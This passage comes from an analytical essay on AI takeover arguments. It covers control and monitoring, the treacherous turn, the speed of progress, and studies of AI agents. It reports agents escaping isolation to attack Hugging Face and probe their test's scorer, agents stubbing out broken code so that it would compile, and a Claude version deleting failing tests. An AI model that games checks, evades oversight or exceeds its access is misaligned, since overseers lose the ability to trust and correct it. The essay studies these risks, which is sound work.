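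Grace suggests that corporations may differ from the AIs in the argument because they consist of humans, who can restrain them to some extent, or because they are less intelligent or less coherent. She thinks an author who relies on one of these differences should make it an explicit part of the argument.

Karnofsky's scenario suggests three ways in which AIs could pose a greater threat than corporations do. A company that plotted against humanity would need the help of its human employees, who could refuse, resign or tell the police. A company staffed by AI copies might not have this problem. It could also grow faster, since it could add workers by adding chips instead of recruiting and training people. Finally, Karnofsky is concerned with all AIs together, whose numbers could rival humanity's, whereas even the largest corporation employs a tiny share of the world's people.

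This reply explains why AIs could be more dangerous than corporations, but it depends on the AIs acting together. Corporations compete, so each has rivals with good reasons to expose or obstruct it. If AIs worked for thousands of competing companies and mostly served their employers' interests, the world might look much as it does now. The comparison therefore casts doubt on the assumption that AIs would act together, which Karnofsky's argument from numbers depends on most.

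Someone who assumes that AI will be superintelligent can answer more easily by using Grace's second difference. A corporation can combine the work of many people, but none of its employees is vastly more intelligent than everyone outside it.

### How quickly AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption wherever mistakes could do serious harm. They and their colleagues examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. They attribute the slow adoption of newer methods largely to safety concerns. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis shows why caution is reasonable. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

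The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published a detailed reply in 2025. It argues that the least cautious adopters determine how fast AI spreads, and that people use chatbots without waiting for institutions to approve them. In one study it cites, 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

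Narayanan and Kapoor respond that what matters is how much people use AI and what they use it for. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 percent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Another study found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

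Hours and types of use are the better measure for predicting effects on jobs or economic growth. A takeover, though, wouldn't require hospitals and law firms to adopt AI. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with AI developers, governments and armed forces. Developers can use their newest models immediately, and little regulation prevents this. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because they think it needs separate treatment, which leaves a serious gap in an argument about power.

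The 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that slow adoption at the start doesn't guarantee slow adoption later. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies.

In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor said that their argument about adoption doesn't cover deliberate misuse. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of AI's economic effects but not their view of its risks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they wrote that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Their case against catastrophic misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They note that automated tools have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale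 for years, and that defenders used them well because they had better access to the systems being tested. In biology, AI may make information easier to find, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical know-how, each of which governments can make harder to get.

They don't expect defenders to win automatically. Schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Astra's discovery of two previously unknown browser flaws gives some support to both sides, because it could help attackers break in or help defenders fix the browser.

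### Limits on learning and self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor think the outside world also limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero took a few hours to teach itself to play chess better than any human, because it could play against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely let cars that drove badly practise on public roads. Learning about medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to restrict too.

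The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. On this view, self-driving cars have taken so long because today's AI needs so much data, and future AI could need less. The project sees no reason for the limit on data efficiency to be at the human level.

One commenter on the reply, who has taught adults to ride motorcycles, doubts that learning from little data explains the teenagers' success. Beginners steer correctly in ways nobody teaches them and they couldn't work out alone, so they may be reusing skills that evolution gave them. That weakens the comparison, although an AI might get a similar head start from earlier training. Even an AI that learned better from data would still need a drug trial to produce data that doesn't exist yet.

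The AI Futures Project thinks the main disagreement is about AI that improves AI. It expects this process to produce systems so capable that estimates of what AI can't do will no longer matter, and that can get round other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Thorstad, doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, but their reason is that better technical design can't overcome the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. They admit in a footnote to the AI as Normal Technology guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

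Narayanan stated this condition more prominently in a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he says that the framework is correct and useful unless or until there is a discontinuity, and explains why recursive self-improvement doesn't worry him much. The guide had made the broader claim that the framework would apply even if AI began improving itself.

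Some evidence from 2026 supports his view of present systems. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, includes one from August on two case studies of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering needed to investigate unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally posed the questions rejected both results. We can't infer from two cases how long this limitation will last.

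### Superintelligence and people with AI tools

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the idea of superintelligence itself, arguing that intelligence isn't well defined across species, let alone measurable on a single scale. In reply, the AI Futures Project cites a tongue-in-cheek 2017 paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues use the same kind of argument to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person, even though it is unclear whether a very long, thin snake is. Similarly, Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew, even if there may be no answer to whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

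This successfully defends the concept, since a large enough gap in intelligence can be real even if we can't measure it precisely. But this defense doesn't establish how much power the gap would bring. Humans have power over tree shrews largely because of the shared knowledge and technology that Grace describes, and Mozart would have had much less of it if he had grown up alone in a forest.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more specifically that some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. They think chess is unusual because enormous amounts of calculation help so much. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, because they think human forecasters are already close to the minimum error that chance makes unavoidable. They make the same prediction about persuading people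 to act against their own self-interest. Their prediction about this harder task could hold even if AI became better than humans at persuasion in general.

The AI Futures Project points out that the best human performance keeps improving. The psychologist Philip Tetlock identified unusually good forecasters, and later researchers found better ways to combine their judgements. A critic writing in 1980 might have mistaken the performance of professional pundits for the limit of human forecasting. But Narayanan and Kapoor think these improvements support their view, because people made them by developing better methods and tools. They count AI among those tools, so in their view progress in AI also improves human performance.

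Grace makes a similar argument about agents, which pursue goals without waiting for instructions at every step. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist using the image generators of late 2022. She says agents might keep some advantages, because there may be no equivalent tool, an agent can take the final goal into account at every stage, and using one's own mental abilities is easier than using a separate tool. She thinks the last advantage matters most for quick tasks, since someone making a major financial decision has time to get out a calculator. On this view, people with AI tools might keep up with agents in scientific research but fall behind in a fast-moving conflict.

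Keeping up in this way would be safe only if the tools were trustworthy. When AI does nearly all the work in a human-AI team, the humans depend on its goals as well as its skill. The AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which the United States and China use AIs to defend against each other, but both AIs are misaligned and make a deal with each other. The project accepts that defence might be possible if some of the AIs were aligned.

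### Access and control

An AI's power also depends on what people let it have. Grace notes that AIs might not own property, vote or receive wages. If owners collect everything their AIs earn, the AIs won't grow rich by being productive. Employers may prefer a slightly less capable human to an AI whose goals they can't check.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. They recommend measures such as auditing systems before deployment, monitoring what they do, and giving each one only the access it needs. In their guide, they say this kind of control doesn't seem particularly hard. They also expect systems to prove themselves in less important roles before anyone gives them consequential ones. However, a scheming AI could pass such trials by behaving well until it had enough power, a scenario Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

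The AI Futures Project agrees that control is useful while AI is close to human level, but doubts that it would work against anything much more capable. It borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and everyone else. A good password is enough against everyone else, but not against Mossad. The project would rather build AIs that don't want to harm us than rely on control.

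In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, AI agents obtained access that nobody had meant to give them, which supports the AI Futures Project's point that restrictions on paper aren't enough. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the remedy is better control, and the breach was far from a takeover. But monitoring gives little protection if the people who need to respond don't hear about the failures. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two earlier incidents that became public only later. One, in May, involved RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and the other was a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

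Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could help settle the question. They therefore reject policies based on numerical estimates of it. The AI Futures Project replies that estimates for nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a non-speculative risk, are also disputed. Two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project also argues that even a danger decades away would be worth preparing for. Uncertainty makes precise probabilities hard to defend, but it does not justify treating the risk as zero.

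### Which premises the objections affect

Some of these objections question whether capability leads to power, while others deny that the capability will exist. They affect some capability premises more than others.

| Objection | Premise it affects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Individual intelligence brings little power | Weak, if it concerns a single AI | A large population of AIs could form a society of its own, and a superintelligence might be far enough ahead not to need one |
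| Corporations haven't taken over | Weak | Corporations have many skilled workers, but none is a superintelligence |
| Institutions adopt AI slowly | Mainly weak | Karnofsky's main scenario needs AIs throughout the economy, while a superintelligence might act from inside one company |
| Superintelligence is incoherent, or there is little room above human ability | Strong | AI can match experts without exceeding them |
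| People with AI tools can keep pace | Both | It denies that a wide gap will open and makes a narrow one easier to manage |
| Experiments and deployment take time | Both | Greater intelligence can reduce these delays but not remove them |
| People can restrict what AI has access to | Both, but more so weak | A superintelligence would be better at getting round restrictions |

Several of these objections don't apply to arguments about people misusing an AI that has a few dangerous capabilities. A terrorist's AI doesn't need legal rights, a society of its own or widespread adoption. These arguments are more vulnerable to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about defences.

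A critic who refutes only the strong premise leaves some of the risk in place. In the invented example from the first section, superintelligence had a probability of 0.3 and the total risk was 17.5 percent. If superintelligence were impossible and AI stopped at expert level in those futures, the total would fall to 4 percent (0.8 × 0.05). If the critic showed only that expert-level AI was harmless, the total would fall to 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor need to establish both points, so they combine doubts about superintelligence with the claim that people can control the AI that does arrive.

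The AI Futures Project argues that even if the critics are right about superintelligence, we would still face AIs as capable as the brightest humans, working many times faster and available in whatever numbers their makers wanted. This fallback argument assumes less than most of the Project's reply, but the Project can't defend it by claiming that superintelligence would overcome the usual obstacles.

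## Whether numbers and speed can replace higher intelligence

That fallback argument and Karnofsky's argument from numbers both assume that large numbers of fast experts can do what a superintelligence is supposed to do. A million AI copies could clearly answer a million customer emails. It is less clear that they could plan a war, invent a weapon or outwit the people watching them, because much of that work may not divide into separate tasks, and a group may have no better ideas than its best member.

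### How far a task can be divided

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the basic limit on parallel work in 1967. Suppose that a fraction *s* of a task must proceed in sequence, and that *N* workers can share the rest equally. Compared with a single worker, they finish faster by a factor of:

Speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

As *N* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, so the speedup approaches 1/*s*. This is Amdahl's law, and Thorstad's point about bottlenecks in self-improvement is an application of it.

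| Copies | Speedup if a tenth of the task is sequential | Speedup if a hundredth is sequential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 |

If a tenth of the task is sequential, the first hundred copies achieve nearly all of the possible gain, and the rest of Karnofsky's 300 million would add very little.

Greater numbers, speed and intelligence shorten different parts of a task. For example, a research project might take one expert 100 weeks, with 90 spent on work that can be divided perfectly among workers, 6 on reasoning in which each step depends on the last, and 4 on waiting for experiments.

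| Who does the project | Weeks needed |
|---|---|
| One expert | 100 |
| Unlimited experts | 10 |
| Unlimited experts who think ten times as fast | 4.6 |
| Unlimited experts who think infinitely fast | 4 |
| The same, but choosing experiments so well that they need half as much waiting | 2 |

Only the last row requires better judgement, which a superintelligence would presumably have. The difference between ten weeks and two could be decisive in a race against a rival, but not for AIs that have years to prepare without anyone noticing.

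Amdahl's law applies to a fixed task that the workers can finish. A large population can also take on more tasks, for example by pursuing a thousand research projects at once. But if a project depends on an idea that none of the experts would ever have, dividing the work among them won't produce it. Bostrom's category of quality superintelligence is meant for tasks like that.

### Advantages and weaknesses of identical copies

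As human organisations grow, they have to train new members, and everyone spends more time keeping up with everyone else's work. A team of 64 people contains 2,016 pairs who might need to talk to each other.

Copies of an AI avoid some of these problems. They share the same weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. A developer can start 500 copies for an afternoon's work and then shut them down. It can also give any improvement in the weights to every copy. A million copies that each worked for an hour would gather 114 years of experience, and a developer could train the next version on all of it. That wouldn't be as useful as 114 years of study by one person who kept choosing what to learn next, because many of the copies would have had much the same experience.

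Copies with the same weights also share blind spots. Suppose each reviewer of a computer program misses one flaw in five. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, all three will miss only one flaw in 125. If they are copies that always miss the same flaws, they will miss one in five however many of them there are. Real copies fall between these extremes, since they may receive different instructions and their answers vary randomly. Agreement among a thousand copies may still provide much less evidence than agreement among a thousand people with different training.

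### Bun's 11-day rewrite

The translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, is a good example of how using many AI agents at once can help. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its roughly 535,000 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days. He ran about 50 workflows in which AI agents wrote, reviewed and corrected code, with about 64 agents working at once at the peak. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests on six computing platforms before he merged it.

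Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours. Sixty-four agents running day and night for 11 days would have worked at most 16,900 hours. On these figures, the agents could have finished sooner just because there were more of them and they didn't stop, even if they were no more productive per hour than the engineers. However, the comparison depends on Sumner's estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude.

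The task was unusually easy to divide. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, and the agents could see from the old code what the new code should do. The first draft didn't compile, and the workflow divided the resulting list of about 16,000 errors among the agents. They could then test their work against a suite of more than a million checks.

Even so, the agents got in each other's way. Early on, some ran commands that set aside or discarded changes in files they all shared. Sumner had to forbid those commands and split the agents into four groups, each with its own copy of the code.

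Later, agents interpreted an instruction to make the code compile as permission to replace broken functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours. A human manager would have found it harder to correct 64 employees so quickly, though 64 employees might not have misread the instruction in the same way.

Two AI reviewers, instructed to look for faults, checked each change. They saw only the new code, not the author's reasoning. They caught serious bugs, but the rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, which Sumner's team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Copies of one model might well all miss that kind of fault, although the test suite missed these too.

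Sumner chose the overall approach, spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. His project is strong evidence that many agents can quickly finish work that has a clear specification and automatic checks, but much weaker evidence that they could devise a good strategy without him.

AI agents also do a growing share of other work inside Anthropic. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based these figures on ratings by its own models. It also released more capable models during those months, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from running more agents and how much from running better ones.

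### When people have to check the work

Most companies don't work the way Sumner did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that the company accepted per engineer each month. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

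The company came close to its target only in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience with it. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The setting was favourable because the company did not limit how much its developers could use the tools.

The extra code created a backlog for the people who had to check it. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. He and colleagues found no increase in how often developers had to undo or repair a change after accepting it. That is reassuring about ordinary bugs, but those figures wouldn't include flaws that nobody has noticed.

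In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for the same problem among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own.

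| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

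A simple version of their model shows how restrictive a value of 0.25 is. Let *A* be the work arriving from AI and *H* the human effort applied to it, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration), then:

Output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

As in Amdahl's law, there is a limit to how much increasing AI's contribution, *A*, can raise output. In this case, doubling *A* raises output by 21 percent, and making it infinite raises output by only 26 percent.

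However, the scarce input in both studies is human attention. A group of AIs working for their own ends wouldn't wait for a person to approve each change. They wouldn't need customers either, so it matters little to a takeover that people didn't spend more time using apps when developers released more of them. The two studies give good reason to doubt that millions of AI workers would quickly multiply companies' output, but they provide little evidence about what those workers could do without human supervisors. Even without supervisors, experiments and construction would still take time.

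Companies can also raise the limit by asking people to check less. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between developers who see human review as the bottleneck and others who think people must stay involved at every step. The software company StrongDM has told its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

Human attention may already be falling in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in open-source AI projects, using signs of human review as a rough measure of attention. Human reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines of code than they had in early 2024. They were also typically about eight percentage points less likely to review code that showed signs of AI authorship.

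Human review slows AI down, but it can also catch an AI doing something harmful. A company that drops review gets more work out of its agents and knows less about what they are doing. Both changes would make Karnofsky's scenario easier to bring about.

### When more attempts don't help

Reviewers delay work that AI can already do. Another limit is that some problems may be too hard for the AI. Mathematics is a good place to look for this limit because a computer can check a proof regardless of how it was found.

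*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unresolved as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

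GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. The difference is small, but it is unlikely to be luck, because Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at those two conjectures, counting repeats, at a cost of between $47 and $271. The weaker models had failed at both with $300 to spend, which was more than Astra needed.

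More attempts and larger budgets did help Astra settle three of the other conjectures, including two that it solved only once in three attempts. But Adamczewski and Bloom also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, and all of them failed. If each attempt had had even a 5 percent chance of success, we would expect eight or nine successes. The full set of attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test.

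If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 70 percent of the time. If the chance is one in a thousand, at least one of a thousand attempts will succeed about 63 percent of the time. Many copies of an AI can therefore make up for a great lack of skill, provided that each attempt has some chance of working and somebody can recognise a success.

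Lean makes it easy to check whether a proof is correct, and a failed proof costs only money. AIs plotting against humanity, by contrast, couldn't test most of their plans in advance, and one failed attempt might alert people to all the others. AIs with better judgement would need fewer attempts, which matters more when a failure could expose the plot than when it only costs money.

The test is limited as evidence about large populations. The weaker models had only one try at each conjecture, so a thousand copies of Sol might still have solved one. Some failures may also reflect the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI's solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The test also measures how well a model answers existing questions, but Adamczewski and Bloom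 note that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder.

The number of solved conjectures also rose quickly. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were in a set of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The total doesn't show how much of this progress came from better models and how much from more attempts.

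### The Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are the clearest real example of a large group of AIs acting together against people's wishes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer in their hacking test worked, rather than to steal the answers.

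One objection to Karnofsky's argument is that AIs might fail to coordinate. These agents coordinated without their developer's permission, and none of them was a superintelligence. But coordination was easier for them than it would be in Karnofsky's scenario, because they were taking a test for the same company and so had similar aims from the start. Even then, about 500 of them didn't take part in the attack. The incident gives no reason to think that AIs from rival companies, doing different jobs, would coordinate.

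The agents also caused harm before their developer realised what they had done. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. So monitoring can fail even when the AIs aren't far more intelligent than the people in charge of them.

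It is harder to say how much the number of agents mattered. The attack involved 700 agents, but it may not have needed that many. One agent with enough skill at hacking might have done the same damage. A takeover would also require the agents to keep working together while people tried to stop them. The attack on Hugging Face didn't test that ability, because it ended a week before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source.

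## How long human-level AI would last, and what that changes

Arguments about large numbers of expert-level AIs apply only until much more capable AI is built. If developers went from expert-level AI to superintelligence in three months, these arguments would cover only those three months, and most of the danger might come afterwards. But an argument that skipped from today's systems to superintelligence would leave out a great deal if the transition took ten years, because people would spend that decade employing, studying and worrying about millions of skilled AIs.

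A long human-level stage would have drawbacks as well as benefits. It would give AIs time to spread through the economy, as Karnofsky's main scenario requires, but it would also give people time to learn how these systems fail.

### What critics say the case for doom leaves out

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI that may be misaligned, describes the omission in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He has a lot of sympathy for the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But to conclude that everyone will die if anyone *ever* builds it, an author also needs one of two further claims:

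- Superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, perhaps because it will come very soon or because weaker AI will have little effect.
- The world will have changed by then, but not in ways that affect the outcome.

Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the claim that the changes won't matter, but barely defend it in their book. He expects that before superintelligence arrives, researchers will have had powerful AI for some time and will often have seen it do unintended things with bad consequences. He thinks that period will offer many opportunities to reduce the risk.

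The same dispute arose in the comments on MIRI's essay "The Problem" when Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, challenged the essay's claim that AI vastly outstrips people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. He thought this was false of chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing and programming. A defender of the essay admitted that the wording was hyperbolic. The defender estimated that chess programs took about 40 years to go from human-like to seriously superhuman play, Go programs took about eight years to go from playing at all to vastly outplaying everyone, and programs that recognise dogs in pictures took about five.

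The defender added that these figures depend on when one starts counting. If a job requires an error rate below 10 percent, a program that can't meet that standard can't do the job, and the first one that can will immediately be faster and cheaper than a person. That helps predict when employers will switch to AI. But the critics cared about how long AI would stay near human *skill*, because that is when people could learn from it.

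One critic listed what several years of human-level AI would change. Everyone would see that AI was a huge deal. Researchers could examine the systems to learn when serious misalignment appears, put them to work on safety research, and use them for tasks too sensitive to trust to a superintelligence. These systems might be misaligned too, but the critic thought people could probably control them.

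The essay's defender asked whether a three-year window would change the conclusion. One critic replied that it would make the question far more complicated and that, after working through it, they thought takeover was three times less likely. The critic didn't explain the reasoning or give a starting probability, so nobody else can check this judgement.

How much a window of human-level AI would reduce the total risk also depends on how likely the window is. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of takeover is 60 percent without a three-year window and 20 percent with one. If the window has a 10 percent chance of occurring, the total risk is 56 percent. If it has a 90 percent chance, the total risk is 24 percent. Two people could therefore agree about how much the window would help and still disagree widely about the total risk.

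Another complaint about the essay was that writers who think both rapid and gradual progress would end in catastrophe shouldn't describe only rapid progress. One critic compared this to expecting an invasion of the United States without knowing whether it will come on the east or west coast. Even if you want a bigger army in either case, the critic argued, you shouldn't tell people that the invasion will come in the east, because they need an accurate description to assess your reasoning.

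A participant who had helped edit the essay preferred a different version of the analogy, in which somebody is shouting about an invasion and the critic complains that they haven't mentioned that an attack on the west coast would be moderately better. The editor wasn't convinced that it would be better, and also thought the essay's intended readers didn't know any geography.

A short introduction can reasonably skip a distinction its readers have never heard of if the conclusion is the same either way, but the critics deny that it is. The editor was 70 percent confident that most of the essay's points would also hold if takeoff were slow, which is a fairly weak basis for saying that the distinction doesn't matter.

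### Yudkowsky's dragons and the first critical try

Yudkowsky answers that extra years don't remove the central difficulty. In his earlier essay *AGI Ruin*, he contrasted AI with ordinary science, where researchers can usually try again as often as they like. He argued that humanity was not on course to solve the necessary problems by the "first critical try", but he didn't claim they were unsolvable in principle.

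In the comments on MIRI's essay, he imagines a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. However much its keepers learn while the dragon is a harmless baby, they will have to apply those lessons to the adult correctly on the first try. It doesn't help if the dragon takes ten years to mature instead of a day. Having a hundred dragons with different owners and growth rates doesn't help either, because at some point the dragons together will be strong enough to destroy the city.

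*Contra Collier on IABIED* defends the book in a similar way. It responds to Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine and thought that people will have more than one chance to reach the goal if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. It replies that the book's core arguments don't depend on a sudden takeoff.

Shlegeris agrees that no plan can avoid all risk when AI first becomes able to take over. But he objects that Yudkowsky needs the much stronger claim that lessons from weaker systems will *probably* fail. A difference between the test and the real situation isn't enough to establish this. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, so Yudkowsky has to say what is different about AI that can take over and why that would defeat the safeguards. Paul Christiano made a similar argument earlier, accepting that people must get alignment right on the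 first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures.

One commenter suggested that AI could be harder to test than cars or satellites, because a capable system might know whether it had a real opportunity to take over. Crash tests are informative because the cars on the road are nearly identical to the ones tested. Satellites are harder to test, since no laboratory fully reproduces years in space. The commenter compared AI to a satellite that runs different code in "test mode" and "launch mode", when the engineers are allowed to test it only in test mode.

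This matters most if the AI is already working against its developers. Shlegeris agrees that this would be frightening, but doubts that AIs will start plotting at about the capability level where they could win. If they start much earlier, developers can catch weak plotters, try remedies and see which ones work. If they become far more capable than people long before they start plotting, developers can use the AIs that aren't plotting to prepare for the next generation.

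In the worst case, the will and the ability to take over arrive close together. The speed of progress then matters a great deal, because two levels of capability that are five years apart at one pace are only three months apart if progress is twenty times faster. A gradual takeoff therefore gives people more time to notice the first plots before one could succeed, although it doesn't guarantee that they will.

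Yudkowsky replied with a scenario, using illustrative numbers, in which two dozen things change between the period when failures are survivable and the period when they aren't. People notice early signs of twelve of the changes. They foresee another six and create them on purpose to study them. The last six are a surprise and cause a third of the solutions that people have developed to fail, and everyone dies.

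Another commenter pointed out that if two-thirds of the solutions still work, everyone dies only if people needed all of them. Suppose there are three safeguards, each with a two-thirds chance of working. If their failures are independent, the chance of survival is about 30 percent when all three have to work and about 96 percent when any one is enough. But if they all fail for the same reason, the chance is 67 percent, the same as with one safeguard.

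It is hard to know in advance whether failures would be independent. The editor who disliked the invasion analogy thought the various hopes for survival would tend to fail together, and gave this as a reason not to add up their chances. Shlegeris questioned the start of Yudkowsky's story. He saw no reason to expect two dozen changes, and said machine learning doesn't normally have so many large discontinuities.

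They also disagreed about what to conclude from existing failures. Yudkowsky noted that a version of Claude was deleting tests its code couldn't pass instead of fixing the code, and that nobody had paused development of more capable AI to solve the problem first. Shlegeris thought that if careful researchers found remedies for this kind of cheating and then scaled up slowly, the remedies would probably still work after another tenfold increase in effective computing power, but he expected real companies to be far more reckless. Yudkowsky answered that the future depends on what people actually discover, not on what they could have discovered.

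On this last point they were answering different questions. Shlegeris was asking whether gradual progress would allow people to learn enough, and Yudkowsky was predicting that people wouldn't learn enough. The dragon story is a good argument that a dangerous first try will come however slowly AI improves. Yudkowsky's conclusion that people will fail it also depends on his expectation that companies and governments would use the time badly.

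### Smooth progress can still be fast

Tom Davidson argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people may not have years to adapt to AI, even if it improves without sudden jumps. He expects AI to keep improving continuously, but thinks it could take less than a year to go from expert level at AI research to being able to easily overthrow humanity.

Suppose there are ten equal steps between expert-level AI and superintelligence, and human researchers take six months over each, or five years in total. If using AIs as researchers makes the work ten times faster, all ten steps take six months, even though the steps are the same size.

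Davidson expects such an acceleration because of the same comparison Karnofsky uses, between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it. He estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4 could run it on about 300,000 tasks at once, at ten tokens a second per task.

He then supposes that each new generation has ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and trains on ten times as much data. Training would take a hundred times as much computation, but generating each token would take only ten times as much, so the number of simultaneous tasks would grow tenfold. Two generations after GPT-4, that number would be about 30 million. If each copy were as good at AI research as an average OpenAI researcher, a company with 300 such researchers could multiply its research workforce by 100,000.

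Davidson called these later models GPT-5 and GPT-6, but they were hypothetical, and his calculations don't apply to the products OpenAI later released under similar names. He also doesn't claim that research would be 100,000 times faster. His figure of less than a year is a best guess from a separate report on takeoff speeds.

The calculation optimistically assumes that all the training hardware is available to run AI researchers. A company would also need some of it to test their ideas and train the next model, so having 100,000 times as many workers would speed up research by much less than 100,000 times. But Davidson's conclusion requires only a modest part of that gain. If the final stretch would otherwise take a decade, as in the forecast by the writer Scott Alexander that Davidson was responding to, a tenfold speedup would shorten it to a year.

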